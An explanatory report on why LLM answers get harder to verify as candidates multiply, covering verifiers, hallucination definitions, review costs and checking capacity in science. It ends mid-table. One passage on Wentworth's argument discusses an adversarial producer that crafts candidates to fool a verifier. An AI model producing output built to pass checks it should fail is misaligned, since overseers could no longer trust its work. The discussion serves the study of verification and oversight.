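# Why the answers of large language models get harder to verify as possible answers multiply, and how hallucination affects trust

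## What are candidate answers, verifiers and hallucinations?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. For most questions, a model can produce many plausible answers, of which only some are right. A person or another program then has to verify the answers, which means deciding which to accept. Verification tends to get harder as the possible answers multiply. It also affects how far people can trust these systems, because models write falsehoods as fluently as facts.

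### Candidates

A model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely one. Because sampling is random, a model can give different replies to the same question. Each answer that a model has generated is a *candidate*. The model that produces it is the *generator*, and the N candidates generated for one question form the *candidate pool*.

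Answers often vary even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, researchers sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. Computers round numbers when they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling at the time. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

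Replies can differ in wording and still agree. The Feynman replies were identical for their first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. Replies to other questions do contradict each other. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

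### Two ways for a solution space to grow

When people say that a question's "solution space" has grown, they may mean that more answers are possible or that a model has generated more candidates. These two meanings are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences.

The *answer space* is the set of all plausible answers to a question, right and wrong. A true/false question has two and a birthday has 365, ignoring 29 February, so a blind guess is right half the time on the first and about once in 365 tries on the second. Test designers can choose the size of the answer space. The benchmarks in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) offer 2, 4, 8 or 32 possible answers per question, so the success rate of blind guessing ranges from 50% down to about 3%. One of them, LEXam, has both a 4-option and a 32-option version.

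Many questions come with no list of options. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. One replied with a statistical term, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another with the name of an investment fund and the third with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, but nothing in the form of the answers shows this. A request for a computer program is even more open, since many different programs may be right and many more may be nearly right.

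The candidate pool also grows when someone samples more answers from a model. A user who asks for a program usually gets one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew at least 200 programs per task from each model they tested on one set of programming problems. They drew 1,000 per task from a weak model called Command Light, to make it more likely that at least one program for each task would pass the tests. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI researchers sampled 10,000 programs for each part of a problem from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. This sampling added candidates without changing how many programs could be written for those problems.

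The size of the candidate pool and the size of the answer space vary independently. Sampling a thousand answers to a true/false question produces a large pool with at most two distinct answers, while sampling one answer to a question about someone's birthday produces a pool of one from an answer space of 365. A larger answer space allows more plausible wrong answers, and a larger pool gives the verifier more candidates to check and more chances to make a mistake.

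A larger pool of candidates increases *coverage*, the probability that at least one candidate is correct. But a user normally wants one answer. The probability that the submitted answer is correct is *verified success*, which can be far lower than coverage if there is no reliable way to pick out a correct candidate.

### Verifiers and their errors

A *verifier* is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. Six kinds recur in the research:

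- An exact answer key holds the right answer in advance, and a program compares each candidate with it.
- Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare what comes out with what should come out.
- A reward model is a model that its developers have trained, often on people's preferences between answers, to give each candidate a numerical quality score.
- An AI judge is a language model that receives a prompt to say whether a candidate is correct.
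- A human reviewer reads the candidate and decides, within the limits of their time and expertise.
- A proof checker tests every step of a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, against fixed rules of logic.

Reward models and AI judges are both neural networks that assess the output of other neural networks. According to *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), a reward model returns a number, whereas a judge reaches its verdict by writing an assessment. Developers use judges largely because having people assess answers is slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes them as a "scalable alternative to human evaluation".

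Stroebl and colleagues distinguish more sharply between proof checkers and nearly all other verifiers. They call a proof checker an oracle, because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. Unit tests and AI judges are imperfect verifiers, which sometimes pass a wrong candidate. Unit tests can do this because they try only some inputs, and a program can give the right output for all of those and still fail on others.

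Verifiers also differ in the kind of decision they make. Some accept or reject each candidate separately, so they can reject the whole pool, while others only rank the candidates. For example, the system in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) generates thousands of programs for each part of a contest problem and has an AI judge compare them in a tournament. A ranking always puts some candidate first, even when every candidate is wrong, so first place is not by itself evidence that an answer is correct.

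Developers often combine the two. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, published in May 2025, reports two sets of coding scores. For the higher set, the company sampled several attempts at each software repair, discarded those that broke the software's existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%.

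Three numbers describe how good a verifier is when it accepts or rejects each candidate, and one set of counts gives all three. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are right, and the verifier decides as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right candidates | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong candidates | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 9 of 18, or 50%.

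When only 10 of 100 candidates are right, a verifier that judges 90% of both right and wrong candidates correctly accepts 9 right ones and 9 wrong ones. A system that submitted one of these 18 at random would be correct half the time, because wrong candidates outnumber right ones nine to one in the original pool. If 50 of the 100 were right, the same verifier would accept 45 right candidates and 5 wrong ones, and its precision would be 90%. Precision therefore depends on both the verifier and the generator, and a figure measured with one generator may not hold for another.

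### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a wrong candidate answer that looks right. A useful verifier must catch hallucinations, since almost any verifier can reject obvious errors such as gibberish or a birthday on 31 February.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a short, commonly used definition of hallucinations: "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This differs from the medical sense of the word, which is perceiving something that is not there. A misspelling is an error but not a hallucination, because it is not a plausible false statement. Researchers disagree about what a statement has to contradict to count as a hallucination, and about whether its tone matters.

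*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the first disagreement. Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any passage of a summary that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean a conflict with facts about the world.

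The standard labels for hallucinations are *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material in the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary reporting that the regulator rejected it. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word is in the question and contains only one.

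"Extrinsic" is the more confusing label because its meaning has changed. In the older usage, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A summary that correctly named the vaccine's manufacturer when the article had not would contain one. In the newer usage, which Kalai and colleagues follow, the statement contradicts the training data or external reality, and a true addition would not count. Cossio's other two terms avoid this ambiguity. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the input, and *factuality* is agreement with the world.

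An answer can be true and still contradict the text the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses the word to first specify what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. A reply is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. For example, a reply that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (it was Jon Fosse) is a hallucination even if it goes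 on to describe Murakami's novels accurately. Claims that the standard cannot settle count as unknown, not false.

The second disagreement is about confidence. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) want to reserve the word *hallucination* for confident errors, meaning false information given without a suitable warning. They argue that if every error counts, a model can be sure of avoiding hallucination only by *abstention*, declining to answer whenever it is unsure, which withholds many answers that would have been right. Counting only confident errors also lets the model give its best answer and mark it as doubtful.

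Liu and colleagues reply that a warning does not repair the underlying mistake. They describe an agent, a model that carries out tasks on web pages, whose picture of a page leaves out the "Submit" button. The agent may truthfully report that it does not know how to finish, but the form remains unsent. They would reserve "hallucination" for errors caused by a wrong picture of the world, and exclude cases in which a model has registered its own uncertainty but answers confidently anyway because its training rewarded that. This exclusion is hard to apply because their formal test covers only the claims in the reply, and a false birthday reads the same whether it came from a wrong picture of the world or from rewarded confidence.

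How researchers define hallucination affects which errors they count. For example, a model might reply "probably 3 July, but I am not sure" when the date is wrong. This is a hallucination if the definition covers every plausible falsehood, but not if it covers only confident ones. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the hedged reply is excluded unless the model attaches a testable figure such as "70% likely". Two published hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same definition. The broad definition is more useful for verification, because a verifier has to reject the wrong date however confidently the model states it. The narrow definition covers only the errors that reach readers without any warning.

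Some researchers also use *confabulation* for a narrower phenomenon. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge, which are therefore arbitrary and may contradict one another from one sample to the next. Kalai's three birthdays are an example. The term excludes errors that a model repeats in every sample, which asking again will not expose.

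Whether a warning helps depends on how accurate it is, which can be measured in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give a simple example of calibration without discrimination. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its scores which answers to doubt.

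*Reliance* means acting on an answer, and it differs from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a chatbot but copy its answer for lack of time, or trust it and still look up a date it gave.

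## When is an answer cheaper to check than to produce?

Looking up a date that a chatbot gave takes a minute. If the chatbot says that no study has linked a certain drug to kidney damage, checking could take weeks, because a single overlooked study would prove it wrong. Having many possible answers slows verification only when the verifier has to rule out the other answers as well as examine the one given.

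### One candidate or every alternative

A Sudoku puzzle takes less work to check than to solve. The solver fills a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A puzzle that starts with 30 digits leaves 51 blank squares, which can be filled in 9^51 ways, or about 5 × 10^48. Someone checking a finished grid only has to confirm that the 30 original digits are still in place and that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit. A puzzle with fewer starting digits can be filled in far more ways, but the check still covers the same 27 groups.

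Suppose a model gives a round trip through 20 cities as the shortest possible. Checking that the trip is under 3,000 km requires adding up 20 distances, but checking that it is the shortest requires showing that no other trip is shorter. From a fixed starting point, the other 19 cities can be visited in 19! orders. This counts each trip twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 trips, or about 6.1 × 10^16. A computer that measured a billion trips a second would need almost two years to measure them all.

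A shortcut known since the 1960s reuses the best partial routes to find the shortest route through 20 cities in a few hundred million steps, which takes a modern computer seconds. Each extra city roughly doubles the work, so 100 cities would take far too long. Other software has proved particular routes optimal on much larger maps, but no known method does this quickly for every map.

Whether a trip under 3,000 km exists is a question of *feasibility*, and whether a given trip is the shortest is a question of *optimality*. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, explains why the first is easier to check. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The feasibility question belongs to NP because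 the trip itself is the evidence. P is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given evidence.

Whether P and NP are the same class is an open question. Most specialists believe they differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find. The common intuition that checking is easier than solving gets much of its support from that belief. But the belief concerns only "yes" answers. One example is not enough to show that *no* trip is under 3,000 km, and nobody has found a form of short evidence that works for every map.

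The same difference appears in ordinary requests. A traveller can check in a minute that a flight costs under £200, but the claim that it is the cheapest covers every airline and connection. A claim that a program is correct covers all possible inputs, and a programmer who runs it once tests only one of them. Even for Sudoku, the claim that a puzzle has only one solution covers every other way to fill the grid.

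The number of possible answers also matters when the verifier has nothing to compare a candidate answer with. A verifier with Adam Kalai's birth certificate could check his birthday however many dates were possible, but without it they couldn't tell "3 July" from the 364 other dates.

### What makes a task easy to check

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five conditions that make a solution easy to check. People agree on what counts as a good solution, a check takes seconds, and many checks can run at the same time. The result of the check also closely follows the solution's real quality, and the check grades solutions by degree, so a developer can tell which of two similar solutions is slightly better.

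Wei offers these as the conditions under which developers can train a model to do a task. Reinforcement learning scores many attempts and makes the successful kinds more likely, so it needs accurate scores that take little effort to produce. From this Wei derives a "verifier's law", which says that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei also says that almost all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, because a test that did not would have struggled to become popular. If so, benchmark scores come mostly from tasks that are easy to check, and they are a poor guide to how models do on tasks that are harder to check.

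One of Wei's examples shows how much the ease of checking an answer depends on the wording of the task. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, worked on finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Wei counts this task as meeting all five conditions. A program can quickly check that the 11 small hexagons fit inside a proposed large one and score the proposal by its size, but it cannot confirm in the same way that no smaller one exists. The quick check verifies an improvement on the previous record, which is enough for training and often enough in practice.

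For other tasks, checking takes about as long as solving. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, a person has to add them again. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) argues that a reader can only be sure of a translated paragraph by translating it again. It also describes a model that searches a million PDF files for a certain table in each and reads the number in the second row and third column. To check any one of those numbers, a person has to repeat the task for that file by opening it, finding the table and reading the number. The usual remedy is to have a second model check the first. *LLM's Verification Problem* calls this circular, because if checking is as hard as solving, there is little reason to trust the checker more than the solver.

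The answer in the PDF example would be easier to check if the model also reported the page number. Most of the work is finding the table, so the reviewer would then only need to glance at that page. Like the route in the travel problem, the page number lets the verifier skip the search. It would not help with translation, where there is nothing to look up.

Checking an answer can also take much longer than producing it. Wei notes that an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. Wei's other example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

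Preparation can make answers easier to check. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial, and with thorough tests, nobody has to read a program line by line to judge it. But someone has to prepare the key or the tests, and this saves time only when there are many candidate answers to check. A key that takes ten hours to prepare adds 36 seconds per answer if it is used for 1,000 answers, but the full ten hours if it is used for one. Developers who run a benchmark thousands of times can spread out the preparation time, but a person with a single question for a chatbot can't. Some questions can't be fully prepared for. Wei's example is "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players helps but leaves out many correct answers.

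### The objection that checking is not easier in general

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, argues that it is circular to use P and NP as evidence that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show whether checking is easier for tasks outside that class.

Wentworth's counterexample is a problem where producing a solution is easy but checking an arbitrary candidate is impossible in general. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. A program that prints "hello" and ends is a solution. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

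Critics reply that a verifier rarely has to handle every possible program. Someone who asked for a program that halts and got one they couldn't understand could ask for a simpler one. One critic compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough would take precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for more sand.

Another reply is that the producer should supply a proof along with the solution, and that the verifier should reject any proof that is too hard to follow. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes appears to require factoring it, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on ordinary computers. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check is quick. Rejecting unclear proofs keeps the false-positive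 rate low but also lowers the true-positive rate, because some of the rejected solutions will be correct.

Wentworth's side answers that this works only if doubtful candidates look doubtful. An adversary, a producer who searches for candidates that will fool the verifier, submits a program that appears to be fine rather than a borderline pile of sand. Computer security has this problem, because an attacker needs only one hole in a program, so a defender has to protect every part of it.

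The critics accept that finding a security hole is hard, but point out that confirming one is usually easy once somebody has found it. People could therefore have one AI system search another's work for flaws, and they would then need to confirm only the flaws it reports. However, an absence of reports would not show that no flaws are left, because "this program has no hole" is a claim about every possible attack, just as "this is the shortest trip" is a claim about every other trip.

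The two sides still disagree about how often a flaw would be hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. The critics know of few examples and conclude that such flaws are rare. Wentworth's side replies that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

Wentworth is right that nothing in complexity theory implies that checking is easier than producing for tasks in general. But much everyday work can be made easy to check, as the critics say, by asking for evidence and rejecting whatever is obscure. The adversarial case matters for language models even if no model intends to deceive, because hallucinations are by definition plausible and so rarely look like borderline cases that a reader would think to send back.

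### What a check costs in human time

For most uses of a chatbot, the verifier is a person with limited time. Suppose a model drafts a report with 40 factual claims, and a reader needs 2 minutes to check each one, or 80 minutes in total. A reader who could have written the report in 60 minutes, including looking up each fact, would lose 20 minutes by using the draft, even though the model produced it in seconds.

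In words, a draft saves time only if asking for it, checking it and repairing it take less time together than writing to the same standard by hand. In symbols, the condition is

g + nc + r < w

where g is the time spent requesting the draft, n the number of claims, c the time to check one claim, r the time to correct the errors found, and w the time to write by hand. With n = 40 and w = 60, the check must take less than 1.5 minutes per claim, even if g and r are zero. The phrase "to the same standard" matters here. People make mistakes too, and if a colleague would have had to check the handwritten report for just as long, the checking time appears on both sides and cancels out. The draft then wins whenever g + r is less than w.

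The reader might decide to skip the check. Suppose each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is then 0.98^40, or about 45%, so more than half of such reports would contain at least one error. Checking a random half of the claims and correcting any errors among them takes 40 minutes and raises the chance of a flawless report to 67%. In practice errors may cluster, for example when a model misreads a source and draws several claims from it. More reports would then be flawless, but the flawed ones would contain more errors on average.

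A claim is worth checking when pd > c, where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the damage an unnoticed error would do, measured in minutes, and c is the number of minutes a check takes. If p is 2% and c is 2 minutes, a claim is worth checking when an error would do more than 100 minutes of damage. That includes a dose in a medical leaflet but probably not a date in a birthday speech.

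More accurate models make each check less productive. At a 2% error rate, a reader checks 50 claims on average to find one error, which takes 100 minutes. At 0.2%, the reader checks 500 claims and spends almost 17 hours. About 8% of 40-claim reports would still contain an error, and a reader who has found nothing wrong for days has less and less reason to keep looking. (How often people do check is a matter for the section on trust.)

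### How much of the output needs review?

The reader of the 40-claim report could save time by knowing which claims to check first. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates how much this would help in regulated finance. The tests covered six kinds of document work, including extracting fixed fields from fund documents, screening names against a reference list, and checking account balances against transaction logs. Four models did each task three times in each of three set-ups, producing 5,093 outputs to score.

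In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage for each piece of output, state its confidence, and decline where the document did not support an answer. In the third, it did all this and then reread and corrected its own work. Ahuja defines the review burden as the share of output that a person must inspect, starting with the least confident, to keep errors in the output to 1% of all pieces. Ahuja used half the cases to set the confidence level below which a person should inspect the output, and the other half to test that level.

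| | Plain | Cites sources and states confidence | Also checks its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output to review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Combinations of task and model within the 1% limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Accuracy before review | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Response time | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

The burden is 100% by definition when a tool gives no sign of its confidence, because the reviewer can't tell what to check first and has to read everything. Citations and stated confidence halved that burden without making the answers more accurate. At a 49% burden, checking the 40-claim report would take about 39 minutes instead of 80, which is less than the hour it takes to write the report by hand.

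Self-checking added little. It lowered the review burden by another five percentage points and raised the share of citations that occur in the source from 93.3% to 95.2%, but it took nearly twice as long as the second set-up. Even the five points are doubtful, because when Ahuja chose the cut-off with hindsight, the self-checking tool needed 47% of its output reviewed, more than the 44% set by calibration. Reviewers following the calibrated rule would therefore have checked too little, which is consistent with the tool having exceeded the error limit in 4 of 20 combinations. The paper describes self-checking as the only set-up that exceeded the limit, but by its own counts the second set-up also did so in 3 of 20.

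These savings came from a weak signal. Ahuja measured how well stated confidence separates right output from wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The second set-up scored 0.63 and the third 0.65. Summaries of real financial filings averaged 0.52, so a reviewer would have done little better sorting them by confidence than at random.

Every model extracted fixed fields without error in every set-up, but accuracy on reconciling accounts averaged 80%. One model scored 32% on reconciliation. It did about as well as chance at telling whether the figures agreed, and much worse at giving the amount of the discrepancy. A short demonstration can hide such failures. Of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 got every element of at least one case right in a single run, but only 32 met a stricter standard that covered accuracy, consistency across runs, real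 citations and informative confidence levels.

Ahuja computed the burden from the tools' output and did not observe a firm or time a human reviewer, so the figures leave out reviewers' own mistakes. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents, which are tidier than real ones, and the pass marks reflect one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. One entry in the study's answer key was also wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and the error was discovered only because a result looked implausible.

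### When the supply of checkers is limited

A company or a scientific field has a fixed number of qualified people, and language models can generate more candidate answers than those people have time to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on this limit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human attention, on experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work.

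| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The theory mainly covers work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Competition pushes firms to use AI for such work anyway, because each firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the cost of hidden errors. Catalini and colleagues think the cost of verification also explains why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first products to succeed. A person can judge each of these in seconds.

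They also expect the number of capable checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs trains fewer future experts. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence where both systems miss the same errors.

All of this assumes that human verification stays slow while automation keeps getting cheaper. The theory also assumes that human time is the fixed resource and that AI agents will work from broad goals, which leave people more to check than narrow instructions would. It allows for investment in monitoring tools and training that would make verifiers more productive, and its pessimistic outcome occurs if that investment falls behind.

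Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simpler formula that makes room for automatic checks. The share of candidates that get a check is

φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)}

where m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, V the available human capacity, κ the human effort per candidate, and G the number of candidates. Suppose machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. Then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, of candidates get a check. If the number of candidates doubles and nobody hires more checkers, the share falls to 40%. If machines can do all the checking, it stays at 100% however many candidates arrive. Formal proofs come closest to this last case, and the section on sources and proofs takes them up.

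There is little evidence that the supply of people who can check answers is already shrinking. Gan found that employment in white-collar jobs that mostly involve producing first versions has grown more slowly than in other white-collar jobs in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. A test detected no decline among entry-age workers, though it could not measure hiring directly. Any loss of future experts would appear only years later, when today's missing trainees would have become senior.

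### Checking capacity in science

Science is a useful place to look for the shortage because journals, conferences and archives count their submissions. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines *verification pressure* as the number of claims arriving in a given period, times the effort needed to check one, divided by the checking capacity. Reviewers can keep up when the pressure is below 1, but at 2 they can check only half the claims. This is the same as Gan's formula with no automatic checking.

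You et al. adjust the effort of checking in this ratio for how decisive the check is. They divide the effort by a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the check settles the matter, so ten hours of work on a check that is half decisive count as twenty. Experts may take months to check a long proof, but their check usually settles the question. A computer simulation may be quick to run but settle little if it leaves out something that matters in reality.

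When reviewers cannot check every paper, they judge the rest by signs such as polish or small gains on a benchmark. In the model of You and colleagues, authors respond by putting more effort into those signs and less into being right, and past a certain threshold they have no incentive to care about the truth. The model is theoretical, with no data to support that threshold, and its bleakest result assumes that checking capacity stays the same while submissions grow.

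Reviewing capacity can grow with the number of submissions. Gan found that the number of reviews per paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has held at about four since 2021 even though submissions have grown. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them, so each reviewer may now be checking less thoroughly.

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, chose to limit the number of papers instead. Its announcement, by Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the figures for three Septembers: 9,869 submissions in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The submissions of September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or more than one for every five papers. From 1 October, arXiv allowed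 each person to submit only two papers a month. Boboris explains that writing speed used to set a practical limit on how much anyone could submit, that AI tools have put this limit in doubt, and that the cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

The total has not fallen under the cap so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions in October, more than in September. One possible reason, which the science blogger telescoper (2026) noticed the day after the announcement, is that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. The total might have been even higher without the cap, but a single month's figure cannot show this.

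Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap on submissions ties the pace of science to its moderators' free time. Avasthi argues that a researcher who works faster with AI is still doing real science, and that the cap holds back good papers along with bad ones. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. This is a real weakness, because a cap on numbers takes no account of quality and so cannot favour better papers. arXiv's figures are only indirect evidence about verification, since its moderators screen papers for basic suitability and do not referee them. The figures show that even this light check has become hard to sustain.

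Individual scientists report a more favourable experience. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

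A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is more than five hours ahead. For these respondents, the break-even condition seems to hold comfortably, unlike in the 40-claim report example. One likely reason is that people choose to use AI for tasks that are quick to check. The figures are also the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI.

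Usage records suggest that scientists check answers selectively. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task called for greater expertise. The records do not cover checks made outside the chat, such as reading a cited paper or repeating a calculation.

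About 44% of the scientists surveyed also said that their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that researchers in computational fields can test such hypotheses entirely on a computer. In the life sciences, a test often requires laboratory work, and in the physical sciences, checking the model's output may be the experiment itself. Codreanu expects human validation to remain necessary in the short and medium term, even if models become very good.

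In a case described in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its result, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI system. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's finding. Penadés could recognise the right explanation immediately because his team had already done the experiments. Another laboratory with the same ranked list would still have had to test the hypotheses.

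Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could help laboratories choose from such lists by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. These aims can conflict because the easiest idea to test may be the least valuable, so someone has to decide how to weigh them. Good scores could help a laboratory get to the right experiment sooner, but the laboratory would still have to run it.

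## Why can more candidates fail to give a more reliable answer?

A laboratory that tested every hypothesis on a list would find the right one if it was there. Software that generates many candidate answers usually has to choose among them with a verifier that makes mistakes, so extra candidates can make it more likely that one of them is correct without making the submitted answer more reliable.

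### How precision limits success

Suppose the software submits one accepted candidate at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for verified success under this rule. The formula uses the solve rate p (the chance that a single candidate is right) and the verifier's true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f.

A candidate is both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts any one candidate with probability

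s = tp + f(1 − p)

It rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N. If it accepts at least one, the submitted candidate is right with probability a/s, however many others also passed. Multiplying the chance that something passes by the chance that it is right gives

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Coverage, by comparison, is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The fraction a/s is the verifier's precision. As N grows, at least one candidate almost certainly passes, and S levels off at a/s. The table shows the results for a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

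| Candidates (N) | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Success, p = 0.05 | Coverage, p = 0.005 | Success, p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 5% | 4% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% | 22% | 8% |
| 500 | over 99% | 49% | 92% | 8% |

At p = 0.05, going from 10 to 50 candidates raises coverage from 40% to 92% but success only from 30% to 48%, and no number of candidates takes success above 49%. Candidates arrive in no particular order, so picking an accepted one at random is equivalent to stopping at the first acceptance. Later candidates are no more likely to be right than that one, so they help only if nothing has passed yet. Under this rule, more candidates never lower the chance of success on a given task. They just stop raising it. (With f = 0, as for a proof checker, the ceiling would be 100%.)

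At p = 0.005 the ceiling drops to 8%. Five hundred candidates bring coverage back to 92%, but success stays at 8%.

A model's solve rate may fall as more wrong answers become plausible. A model that knows someone's birthday will give it no matter how many dates are possible, but a model that is guessing does worse as the number of possible answers grows.

| Possible answers | Chance that a guess is right | Chance that an accepted guess is right |
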